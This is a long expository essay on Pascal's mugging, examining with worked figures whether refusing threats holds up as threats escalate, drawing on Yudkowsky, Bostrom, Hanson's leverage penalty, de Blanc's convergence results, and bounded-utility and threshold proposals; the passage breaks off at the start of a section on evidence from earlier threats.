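# Whether a policy of refusing threats survives threats that keep growing

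## The problem, and what can grow from one threat to the next

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will cause. An unarmed stranger asks for a small sum and claims, without evidence, that something enormous depends on the answer. He is almost certainly lying. But if the target multiplies how much each outcome matters by how likely it is, a large enough claim outweighs any amount of doubt, and the target hands over the money. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet however unlikely God is. *Pascal's Mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, describes the mugging as a finite analogue of the wager.

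Most people would refuse to pay, and many would like to refuse as a matter of policy. But the policy has to survive the next threat as well as this one, and nothing obvious stops the stranger from coming back with a larger threat.

### The two original cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined someone who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power (about 7.6 trillion), 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

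Yudkowsky chose the number because it is huge but short to write. In some formal theories of reasoning, a hypothesis starts with a lower probability if the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. Adding a few characters to the description can then increase the threatened death toll by a far larger factor than it reduces the probability. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that nothing would stop a machine built to follow the calculation strictly from paying. He had no satisfactory answer and put the problem to his readers.

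Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with rising stakes. A mugger threatens to shoot Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he instead offers to return double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines. The mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents, or 100 livres, and Pascal declines again, though he grants a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man would keep his promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, which would be a bargain at those odds. Pascal reasonably replies that the 1-in-1,000 chance applied to a promise of 100 livres. He thinks he is much less likely to receive 20,000, and he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

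So far Pascal is safe, because his confidence drops as the offer grows. To get round this, the mugger first stops offering money and claims magical powers that can supply any finite quantity of happy life, so his means no longer limit what he can promise. Then, before naming an amount, he asks Pascal for the probability that he will deliver on any promise at all, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, or one "util", so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, an expected gain of 100 utils in exchange for one. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

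### The one-shot rule

Pascal is calculating expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, illustrates this with a fair coin that pays six dollars on heads and costs four on tails. The expected gain is half of six minus half of four, or one dollar, so an agent who wants money should accept the flip.

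For a threat, the calculation needs three quantities: the cost of the demand, *c*; the size of the threatened harm, *H*; and the target's credence, *p*, which is the probability it gives to the harm following if it refuses but not if it pays. If the harm is equally likely either way, paying does nothing to prevent it and its size is irrelevant, but even a minute difference can give the threat force. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths any more likely than paying would. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate, and a third doubted that generalizations about people apply to a being with powers from outside the universe.

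Expected harm is *p* × *H*. The one-shot rule is to consider this threat alone and pay exactly when expected harm exceeds the cost of paying.

Suppose paying costs 1 and the target's credence in the threat is one in a million. A threatened harm of 1,000 gives an expected harm of 0.001, so the target refuses. At 100,000 the expected harm is 0.1, and the target still refuses. At one million the expected harm equals the cost of paying, and at two million it is 2, so the target pays. The tipping point is *c*/*p*, the cost of paying divided by the credence. A more sceptical target with a credence of one in a billion has a tipping point of a billion, which is a thousand times higher, but a threatener can name that figure just as easily.

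### What rises, and who raises it

A rising sequence is a series of threats or offers, each larger than the one before. "Larger" can mean different things, and the one-shot rule's recommendation depends on which is meant.

In Bostrom's dialogue the demand is always the same wallet, and only the promise grows. A target whose credence stays fixed will refuse at first, then pay once the promise is large enough. If only the demand grows, the target will pay at first and then refuse. For example, if the threatened harm is 5 million and the credence is one in a million, the expected harm is 5, so the target will pay 1, 2 or 4, but not 6. But a threatener who returns with the same threat after each payment can collect 1, then 2, then 4, and the target will have paid 7 to avoid an expected harm of 5, unless the broken promises lower its credence along the way.

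The worst case is when the demand and the threatened harm grow together. A commenter in the forum thread *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that whoever can extract five dollars this way can adjust the numbers to extract ten, then a hundred, then a house, a year of slavery, or a lifetime as a mind-controlled puppet. He concluded that giving up the five dollars is a bad bargain because the last exchange plainly is. Another participant objected that a target who does the sums will not accept this reasoning, since losing large amounts of money, or even launching missiles that kill billions, is far too small a harm to compare with 3^^^^3 lives multiplied by any conceivable probability. The objection correctly describes what the one-shot rule implies. Whether that justifies puppethood or discredits the rule depends on whether one is more confident in the rule or in the judgment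 that puppethood is a bad bargain. Most people who have written about the mugging find it absurd to accept puppethood.

Such sequences are easy to produce because the threatener can enlarge the claim just by saying so. The mugger can threaten any harm he can describe, while a robber is limited by the weapon he is holding. One of Yudkowsky's commenters observed that even a being with real powers would do better to exaggerate them by a factor of ten or a hundred and ask for six or ten dollars.

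It also matters who raises the offer. Bostrom's mugger is one man who improves his offer after each refusal until Pascal gives in and loses one wallet. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continued the story with a gang. Its members ask their victims how likely they think it is that the mugger is honest, then offer enough to persuade them, so Pascal will lose another wallet to someone else tomorrow. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger repeats the deal until the agent is broke.

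*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) describes another way a mugger can use a crowd. Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise shrinks as the promised number of days grows, which protects him at first. The mugger then summons colleagues. If he was going to offer *x* days of bliss, 2 to the power of *x* others will silently promise the same, and Pascal's expected gain again has no limit. Adding threateners can therefore enlarge a threat as well as repeat it.

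### Threats and offers

Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat, while Bostrom's makes an offer, at least once he discovers he has no gun. Kiener gives the usual distinction in the encyclopedia article *Coercion*: a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline, an account of how things would otherwise have gone.

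The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an example in which the choice of baseline determines whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing today. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline, which makes the proposal a threat. Later writers have criticized him for making the answer depend so heavily on the recipient's preference.

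The distinction between a threat and an offer makes no difference in the one-shot calculation. Missing out on a gain of a million by refusing weighs the same as losing a million by refusing, and *H* can stand for either. The distinction does matter for a policy of refusal. If someone would threaten only a target that might pay, a reputation for never paying leaves the target as well off as if that person had never existed. But if someone would make a genuine offer only to a target that might accept, the same reputation makes the target miss the gain. A useful test is therefore to ask what would have happened if the speaker had never had any hope of being paid. By this test, the slave owner's proposal is an offer if he would have kept beating the slave anyway, and a threat if he started the beatings so that he could be paid to stop.

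Some dangers arise without anyone hoping to be paid. The commenter who worried about becoming a puppet made an exception for what he called Pascal's Incoming Meteor, a small chance of a vast natural disaster that five dollars might help avert. With a meteor, there is nobody to change the terms, and nobody gains by refusing to pay.

### The challenge, stated exactly

Suppose that the target's credence never falls below some floor *e* greater than zero, however large the threat. Suppose also that its utility is unbounded, so there is no limit to how bad or good an outcome can be for it. Bostrom's Pascal, for example, values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and so on without end. Now let the target refuse a threat because the expected harm is smaller than the cost *c*. The threatener only has to name a harm *H* greater than *c*/*e*. The expected harm is then at least *e* × *H*, which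 is more than *c*, so under the one-shot rule the target should now pay. Any refusal that rests on expected harm can be overturned by a larger threat in this way. Russell quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who made a similar point in 2019 when he wrote that however low Pascal's non-zero probability is, some utility is high enough to make him hand over the money.

Both suppositions are needed. If the worst possible outcome had a badness of 500,000, a target with a credence of one in a million would never face an expected harm above 0.5, so it could refuse every threat and keep its 1 unit of value. But a ceiling on value creates another problem. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an immortal agent for whom pleasure beyond 20 billion units adds no value. Once it reaches that limit, no action is better than any other, so it has no reason to avoid starving.

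Bostrom's Pascal makes a mistake when he accepts a floor, meaning a single chance above zero that every promise has at least. He was only committed to giving each particular promise some chance above zero, and such chances can keep shrinking without a floor, as the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does without ever reaching zero. The mugger gets him to accept the floor by asking about "any promise" before naming one. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal notices this and declines to give odds until he has heard the reward. He compares the trick to a game of naming the higher number, in which "the person who goes second can always win!" However, the mugger can still succeed without a floor, as long as credence shrinks more slowly than the harm grows.

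The argument overturns only refusals that rest on expected harm. Someone who follows flat refusal, the rule of never paying whatever the size of the threat, for its own sake can still refuse every threat in the sequence. But most people who favour flat refusal do so because they expect it to turn out better, which is a calculation of expected harm and so is open to the same argument.

### One mugging or many

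So far the target has considered each threat on its own. A 2010 forum discussion distinguished a one-shot mugging from an iterated one. One participant argued that the iterated version is more common in real life and easier to solve. He reasoned that false threats vastly outnumber true ones, so a target that gives everything to the first mugger will have nothing left for the real one, and it should investigate before it pays. His opponent replied that if builders know an artificial agent will do badly in the one-shot case, they should leave it switched off, however well it does in other cases.

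*Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* uses "one-shot" in a different sense, for a gamble that someone takes only once, with no long run in which the odds can even out. Its example is a casino with a die of 10^(10^100) sides that takes ten paperclips a roll and gives 3^^^^3 for a one. With enough rolls, a win becomes likely. Repeated muggings don't make a payout likely in the same way, because meeting a thousand liars is not like rolling a fair die a thousand times. The post also observes that any finite series of decisions can be recast as a single choice among complete strategies, and this does apply to repeated threats. Choosing a policy for a whole series of threats is then one large decision, and a tiny probability of a vast harm can dominate it just as it dominated the small ones.

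Repetition alone does not justify refusing. Russell's Pascal is delighted to hear about the gang, because more muggers mean more expected utility. He even commits to a plan a day in advance, and the plan is still to accept every offer in which *p* × *u* is greater than 1, where *u* is the promised number of happy days. Earlier encounters matter only if they change one of the quantities in the calculation.

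They could do so as evidence. If the target has refused a hundred threats and nothing has followed, it should perhaps find the next one less credible. They could also affect who threatens next. One of Yudkowsky's commenters feared that if people learned he paid, anyone with a big enough number could control him, and the puppethood commenter expected to be mugged less often if he had a record of defiance. In that case paying costs *c* plus whatever losses the payment invites.

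Either consideration can greatly raise the threat size at which the target pays. With a cost of 1 and a credence of one in a million, the target pays above a million. If experience cuts its credence a thousandfold, it pays above a billion. If paying would also invite later losses worth 9, the total loss from paying is 10 rather than 1, and the target pays above 10 billion. These increases help against a threatener with limited means, but if the threats grow without end, they only postpone the payment. For the target to refuse threats of every size, the evidence has to count for more as the threats grow, or the losses that payment invites have to grow with them.

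A target that wants to know whether its refusals will last therefore has several questions to answer, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Does its credence fall fast enough, as threats get larger, to keep expected harm below the cost of paying?
2. What do earlier threats, and what came of them, show about this one?
3. Should it keep its resources back in case a larger and more believable threat arrives later?
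4. How will paying or refusing change the number and kind of threats that it receives?
5. Given all that, which rule should it adopt before the next threat comes?
6. Will it be able to keep to that rule when a very large threat is in front of it?

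## Whether credibility falls fast enough as threats get larger

A larger threat is usually harder to believe. A threat to break a window, which most people could do, is more credible than a threat to blow up the sun, which nobody could. If a target's credence falls quickly enough as the threatened harm grows, the expected harm never reaches the loss from giving in. The target can then refuse every threat in a rising sequence just by following the one-shot rule, without needing a policy of refusal.

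### What hearing the threat does to its credibility

A participant in the 2010 forum discussion of one-shot and iterated muggings split the target's credence into parts. The tool was Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the evidence here is the threat itself. Take the probability that a threatener could do harm *H*, given that he has threatened to, and multiply it by *H*. The result equals:

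P(threat | ability) / P(threat) × P(ability) × *H*

The bar means "given". P(ability) is the probability, before the threat is made, that the threatener could do that much harm. P(threat | ability) is the probability that he would make this threat if he could carry it out, and P(threat) is the probability that he would make it whether or not he could. Dividing the second probability by the third gives the factor by which the threat should raise or lower the target's estimate that he has the ability. Someone with the ability may still not use it, or may use it even after payment, so the formula gives an upper limit on expected harm.

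Each of these parts could depend on *H*. The participant thought that P(threat) would be of moderate size for a number like 3^^^3, which is quick to say. A threat of harm that takes pages to specify would be rarer and so, by the formula, more credible, but a mugger has little time to recite it. The participant also assumed that P(threat | ability) does not shrink as *H* grows, and regarded the opposite view as wishful thinking. On these assumptions, the answer depends on how fast P(ability) shrinks. If it shrinks at least as fast as 1/*H*, expected harm stays under a fixed ceiling, and refusal is safe as long as that ceiling is below the cost of paying. If it shrinks more slowly, the expected harm from a large enough threat exceeds the cost of paying.

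In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan dispute the usual view of P(threat | ability), the probability that someone able to carry out the threat would make it. They argue that a being who can hand out quadrillions of happy days has little use for Pascal's wallet, while a fraud has an obvious use for it. The demand is therefore evidence that the mugger lacks the power, so the mugger's claim to have it should lower Pascal's credence in that claim, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose that the claim raises it.

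Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the prior probability that a stranger has superpowers is one in a million. Suppose a being with superpowers would stage a mugging with probability one in a billion, and an ordinary stranger with probability one in 10,000. An ordinary stranger is 100,000 times more likely to make the demand, so Pascal's credence in the mugger's superpowers drops to about one in 100 billion.

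With a fixed drop of that kind, the target still pays once the threat is large enough. To protect the target against threats of every size, the ratio would have to keep falling as the claimed powers grew, and it is hard to see why it should. A being who can create a million happy lives already has no need of ten livres, and the power to create a googol (10^100) of those lives would not reduce that need any further.

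### How fast is fast enough

Suppose the target's credence is *k* × *H*^(−*a*), where *k* is a small constant and *a* sets how steeply credence falls. Expected harm is then *k* × *H*^(1−*a*). With *k* at one in a million and the cost of paying at 1, three values of *a* give these expected harms:

| Threatened harm | *a* = 3/2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 0.001 |
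| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 10^-6 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^-15 | 10^-6 | 1,000 |

When *a* is above 1, larger threats are less worth paying than smaller ones. When *a* is exactly 1, expected harm stays at *k* however large the threat is, so the target either refuses every threat or, if *k* is larger than the cost of paying, pays every one. When *a* is below 1, expected harm grows without limit as threats get larger. At *a* = 1/2, a target that gives a threatened harm of 10^12 only one chance in a trillion still does no better by refusing, and under the one-shot rule it should pay any larger threat. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* used this rate of decline. He wrote that even a chance of one over the square root of 3^^^3 that the mugger is honest would leave more than enough doubt for an unimaginably large threat to work.

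The tipping point is (*c*/*k*)^(1/(1−*a*)), which rises very steeply as *a* approaches 1. It is 10^12 at *a* = 1/2, 10^60 at *a* = 0.9 and 10^600 at *a* = 0.99. The larger of these values would be enough protection against a threatener with limited means. But a threatener who only has to name a number can write 10^600 in six characters, and nobody can measure their own scepticism well enough to be sure that the credibility they give a threat falls with an exponent of 1 rather than 0.99.

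The threatener also chooses how large a threat to make, so credence that falls steeply across most sizes gives no protection if it stays high at a few.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

The case that worried Yudkowsky has this weakness. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), written six years after his original post, explains the difficulty in bits. The simplicity penalty halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit of program. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts at about one in a million, and bringing the odds to even takes evidence about a million times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence this strong is common. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results comes to believe in a sequence that had a probability of about one in a million beforehand.

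Suppose a mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. A sceptic can reply that the full story, including the laws of a higher universe and the state of mind of the being who runs ours, would surely take more than 332 bits to write out. Its prior probability would then be below 2^-332, or about 10^-100, which is low enough to cancel the size of the offer. But if the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the same reply requires the story to take about a googol bits. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, even though the mugger needs only one word to name the larger number.

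Most numbers of that size do need an enormous description, because they have no pattern that a program could exploit. The shortest description of a typical number *H* is about as long as *H* written in binary, so the simplicity penalty is roughly 1/*H*, which is about the rate the target needs. But the only numbers of that size that a mugger has time to say are the rare ones with short descriptions, such as a googolplex or 3^^^^3, and credence hardly falls at all for those.

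Bostrom's mugger therefore won only because Pascal had accepted a minimum probability for the mugger's claim. The mugger's final offer was 10^18 days, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random stranger being lord of the simulation. He reckoned that only a number built by at least two rounds of exponentiation could outgrow a simplicity penalty.

One could penalize a hypothesis for the running time and memory its program would use, as well as for its length. Simulating 3^^^^3 people would use a great deal of both. Yudkowsky considered this penalty in the original post and called it a hack that solves the problem but may not be true. The penalty would also count against ordinary astronomy, since a program that painted galaxies on a backdrop as tiny lights would need less memory than one that contained real galaxies.

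### The leverage penalty

In a comment on the original post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed instead that a hypothesis should lose probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate would depend on you if it were true. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. An encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, gives the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10^*n* people as roughly 1 in 10^*n*.

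Hanson justified the penalty on the grounds that very few people can hold the fate of a vast population. *Pascal's Muggle* develops the argument by assuming that a person is solely responsible for an event only if no more than ten people's decisions led to it, and that any one person's fate can depend on at most ten such events. Then someone picked at random from everyone who exists has at most a 100/*X* chance of being solely responsible for the fate of *X* people. This is the case *a* = 1. A mugger who raises his threat from 3^^^3 lives to 3^^^4 gains nothing, because his credibility falls in proportion.

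The standard objection is that a target with such a prior can never learn that a large claim is true. Yudkowsky imagines someone who refuses to give five dollars to a man offering to save a googolplex lives, and who still refuses after the man tears open the sky. The target began with odds of one in a googolplex, so it would need about a googol bits of evidence, more than human senses could take in. It also rejects simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give people now alive far more influence than its prior allows.

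The objection has little force for claims on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support about 10^80 centuries of life. He puts the prior probability of being one of the hundred billion humans on whom all that life depends at around 10^-68. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome those odds, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room. The problem arises only with numbers like a googolplex, where the target can never come to believe the claim.

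Even there, the target can act on the evidence without believing the claim. Suppose the open sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is telling the truth. The target's credence that he will save 3^^^3 people rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. The expected benefit is then a billion lives for five dollars, so the target pays. It would also pay if he promised 3^^^4 lives on the same evidence, but it would refuse either offer on his word alone. This is close to ideal for a target that faces a rising sequence of threats, because the threatener has to provide more evidence and gains nothing by making a larger claim.

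Yudkowsky was still uneasy, because it seemed odd to hand over money while holding that the chance of its doing any good was 10^9/3^^^3. If he saw the sky torn open, he thought he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. His imaginary mugger replied that no lifetime of human experience could favour a claim by more than about 10^(10^26) to 1. If a torn sky would make Yudkowsky take the claim seriously, the mugger argued, he must already give it a probability of at least about 1 in 10^(10^26), which is enough to justify paying when 3^^^3 lives are at stake. Yudkowsky answered that he would rethink his priors if the sky really opened, but not because someone asked him to imagine it. He accepted that this position is logically incoherent, but defended it as reasonable for a thinker with finite computing power.

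That defence works less well against a mugger who can stage a demonstration than against one who only talks. If the demonstration persuades the target to drop the leverage penalty, which had made the size of a threat irrelevant, the same mugger can start naming larger numbers.

The penalty is also not enough on its own. If paying five dollars has exactly a 1/3^^^3 chance of saving 3^^^3 people, it saves one life on average, so it is still worth paying. In Yudkowsky's example, the target negotiates and pays a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. Yudkowsky proposes applying the simplicity penalty as well, which makes *k* small in the formula above. He called the result his best current idea and the problem "wide-open".

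Another worry is that a target who adopts extreme disbelief because believing the threat would have bad consequences is reasoning backwards. It should form its beliefs first and then decide what to do. Hanson's counting argument partly answers this objection by giving a reason for the disbelief that has nothing to do with muggers. Yudkowsky extends the argument from counting people to counting points in a network of causes and effects, which would seem to cover a vast number of days in one life as well as a vast number of lives. But the argument would have nothing to count if a mugger threatened some number of units of whatever the target minds most, with no population or stretch of time that the units correspond to.

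### When expected utility has no value

So far the target has weighed only the harm named in the threat. A full calculation of expected utility also covers everything else that might follow from the target's choice, including threats that nobody has made. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that, for a large class of agents, this calculation has no answer.

The agent studied by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, faces an unknown environment that takes in one whole number and gives out another. The proof needs three conditions:

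1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen, where "computable" means that a program could carry it out.
2. These probabilities stay above some positive floor, which may sink from one hypothesis to the next but only as fast as a program could calculate.
3. The agent's utility is unbounded, and at least as large in absolute value as some unbounded function that a program could calculate.

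The proof uses a function *B*(*x*), defined as the largest number that any of the first *x* programs in a list of all programs outputs on the input in question. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each value of *B*(*x*), de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the agent's past observations and then delivers a utility of at least *B*(*x*). Because of the floor on probability, these hypotheses can become less probable only at a computable rate, while their utilities grow as *B* does. Infinitely many hypotheses then contribute a term (probability times utility) of size 1 or more, which keeps the sum from converging. The sum always converges if utility is bounded, so for computable utility functions, expected utility is well defined if and only if utility is bounded.

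The theorem implies that neither paying the mugger nor refusing has an expected utility, so the one-shot rule doesn't favour either choice. Experience doesn't help, because each of the troublesome hypotheses is already consistent with everything the agent has observed.

Adopting a policy runs into the same problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) describes an agent that alternates between acting and observing forever, and that judges whole policies for doing so. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any computable policy is either infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower limit, either minus infinity or undefined. This applies to always refusing threats as well as to always paying. De Blanc thought the assumption most open to philosophical question was that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, as if a person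 cared about seeing their family well and not about the family itself.

Yudkowsky expected the combined leverage and simplicity penalties to make the sum converge. If they do so for an agent that has a computable, unbounded utility function and rules out no computable hypothesis, then the second condition of De Blanc's theorem must fail. This position is consistent, but the agent could not calculate even a rough lower limit on its own credences from the descriptions of the hypotheses, because any positive limit a program could produce would be too high for some of them.

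*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments, to a wider class of utility functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing predictions as total ignorance, and they calculate expected utilities on that basis. A better treatment of incomplete predictions would not by itself remove De Blanc's difficulty, which comes from hypotheses that predict complete histories with vast payoffs.

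### Pascal writes down a formula

Hiller and Hasan's dialogue works through the same difficulties with explicit numbers. Having declined to quote odds for "any promise", their Pascal agrees to supply a formula. He puts the probability of receiving a promised *x* days of bliss at:

1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000))

The probability that the mugger will deliver is about one in a billion for a promise of one day. For larger promises it falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of days promised, *x*, so the expected gain never reaches a millionth of a day. This is very nearly the case *a* = 1, and it protects the mugger's target however large the promise is.

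The mugger then has Pascal work out the value of the deal before hearing how many days he will be promised, so Pascal has to assign odds to each number. He guesses a one-half chance of one day, a one-quarter chance of two days, and so on. Hiller and Hasan give his total as about 10^-9 days, but it is nearer 2 × 10^-9, because the average promise under these odds is two days and each promise has about one chance in a billion of being kept. Either figure is worth far less than ten livres, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

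Next the mugger calls up his silent colleagues, 2^*n* of them for a promise of *n* days, and his Boss vouches for them. Their number exactly cancels Pascal's odds against large promises. As *n* grows, the amount each value of *n* adds to the total approaches one-millionth of a day, so the total over all values of *n* is infinite. Pascal protests that he gives the story about the others only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite total divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

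The Boss increases the reward without increasing the number that determines Pascal's doubt. The crowd promises *n* × 2^*n* days in total, but Pascal's formula still depends only on *n*. Waiting to hear the number would not help him. If each of 2^100 people promises 100 days, his formula gives an expected gain of more than 100,000 days even after he divides by 1,000 quadrillion.

Pascal thinks he has met this problem before, in the St. Petersburg game. A player wins 2^*n* roubles if a coin comes up heads *n* times before the first tails, and the expected prize is infinite because the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Pascal paid a million roubles to play and won four. The mugger replies that his offer is harder to escape because he doesn't have to produce anything, while the St. Petersburg house had to produce a coin and some evidence of funds. He adds that since anyone might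 secretly be the mugger, his offer could stand open at every moment of Pascal's life.

Pascal's answer is to change the formula, replacing *x* in the denominator with 2^*x*. The total shrinks to a minute fraction of a day. (Hiller and Hasan print 10^-25, and the figures they state give about 5 × 10^-24.) The mugger accepts the mathematics but asks what justifies the new formula, given that Pascal was content with the old one until it cost him his wallet. Pascal admits that he has no independent reason, and sums up his position as a choice among four options:

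1. He can give a probability that has a floor above zero, and the mugger will name a reward large enough to overcome it.
2. He can let the probability fall at the same rate as the rewards grow, and the sum over possible rewards will diverge as in St. Petersburg.
3. He can make it fall exponentially faster, and then revise it whenever the mugger thinks of something new, which is ad hoc.
4. He can refuse to give probabilities, and will then have to explain why he gives them for anything else.

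The revised formula is weaker than either Pascal or the mugger notices. It yields a tiny total only because Pascal still thinks large promises are unlikely to be made. Once the mugger has named *n*, and the crowd has promised *n* × 2^*n* days, the expected gain is about *n* millionths of a day. Pascal now divides this by 10 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the crowd, but if each member promises 10^25 days, the expected gain is still 1,000 days. To keep the expected gain small, his credence must fall at least as fast as the whole reward grows, but it falls only as fast as 2^*n* grows.

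Hanson's penalty would give Pascal the reason he lacks. It applies to everything that depends on his choice, however many people are promising it, so he could have adopted it before the Boss appeared and kept it afterwards. Hiller and Hasan argue instead that unmentioned but equally likely rewards for refusing offset the ones the mugger promises.

### Capping expected harm by decree

A target can also keep its credences and put a ceiling on how bad it counts any outcome as being. De Blanc's expected-utility sums then always converge. But to justify refusing however large the threat, the ceiling times the target's credence must be less than the loss from paying. With a ceiling of one billion and a credence that stays at one in a million, expected harm can reach 1,000, so a target that would lose 1 by paying should still pay.

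Bounded utility is easier to accept for a person's own comforts than for the welfare of others. Someone may want one puppy and not ten. But if harming *N* people is bad, harming another *N* just like them seems equally bad, and a bound on utility implies that at some point the additional harm hardly matters.

The alternative is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Hiller and Hasan cite Monton and Kosonen among the philosophers who have discussed this approach, and Isaacs and Wilkinson for detailed arguments against it. If the target's credence in the mugger is below the threshold, the target can ignore him. But the probability of an event depends on how finely one describes it. The mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments, each a quadrillionth of a second after the last. The chance of his doing it at any one of those moments is negligible,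 yet Pascal would be foolish to ignore the danger. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, if the threshold lies between the probability for a single moment and the overall probability, whether one should ignore the risk depends merely on the description one picks.

Even with an agreed way of describing events, both remedies have a cost that the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas made precise. A sequence of trades brings it out. Start with one happy year for certain. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the probability of getting it by a tenth of one per cent. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the reward is 10^50,000 years, and the chance of receiving it is about 2 in 10^22. There are three ways to respond:

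- Accept every trade, and give up a certain good for a minute chance of a vast one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is how Pascal loses his wallet.
- Refuse some trade along the way, although it offers a vastly larger reward at almost the same probability. They call this timidity.
- Accept that each ticket is better than the one before and deny that the last is better than the first. Preferences of this kind are not transitive, and whoever has them can be led round in a circle.

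Bounded utility and probability thresholds both produce timidity. With bounded utility, once a reward's value is within a tenth of one per cent of the ceiling, no larger reward can make up for the next cut in probability. With a threshold of one in a million, the target refuses a trade that takes the probability just below that, even if the reward grows by a factor of a googol. When facing threats, a timid target will accept an enormously greater harm to make it very slightly less likely.

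Timidity is a real drawback, though mostly in choices that few people ever face, while recklessness lets anyone who can name a large number control the target. A target that dislikes both can avoid them, because the trades come with known probabilities and a mugger's threat does not. Under a leverage penalty, the target would rarely face a vast harm probable enough to tempt it. It could multiply probabilities by values in the ordinary way and still refuse the mugger, but only while it could defend the penalty as a prior.

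Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, drops the requirement to maximize expected utility and defends a weaker rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The rule forbids only dominated options, so on its own it is very permissive. But Tarsney adds that an agent who cares about the total value in the world is deeply unsure how much value the world already contains. Under enough of this background uncertainty, ordinary good bets come to dominate their alternatives, and the agent has to take them, but bets that depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs seldom become dominant.

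Suppose paying costs 1 and the credence in the threat is one in a million. Paying lowers the value of the world by 1 for certain, so it takes the world below a given level if the background value lies no more than 1 above that level. Refusing can take the world below the same level only if the threat comes true, which has a one-in-a-million chance however large the harm. So if the background value has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling within some range one unit wide, paying does not dominate refusing, and no increase in the threatened harm can change that. At *a* = 1/2, expected harm grows without limit but credence keeps falling, so threats beyond a certain size can never make payment compulsory.

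The protection weakens as background uncertainty grows. If no interval one unit wide has even a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the background value, a large enough threat can make paying compulsory even when the target's credence in it is only one in a million. The background uncertainty of Tarsney's agents covers the value of the whole world. Even where the protection holds, Tarsney claims only that declining the gamble is rationally optional, so a target that follows the rule may either refuse the mugger or pay him.

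## What earlier threats tell you about the next one

A target whose credence in a threat falls too slowly as the threat grows may still be helped by experience. Earlier threats can change its estimate of how often threats arrive, how many are genuine, and whether a particular threatener is bluffing. A threat is genuine if the harm follows when the target refuses, and empty if it does not. To separate the evidence that threats provide from the incentives that the target's responses create, we assume that threateners know nothing about how the target has behaved, so paying or refusing does not affect who threatens it next.

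### How often threats arrive

In *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, the commenter who worried about becoming a puppet argued that one mugging makes another more likely. He concluded that anyone who meets a mugger should protect their freedom to decide, because they will probably face more decisions with equally enormous stakes.

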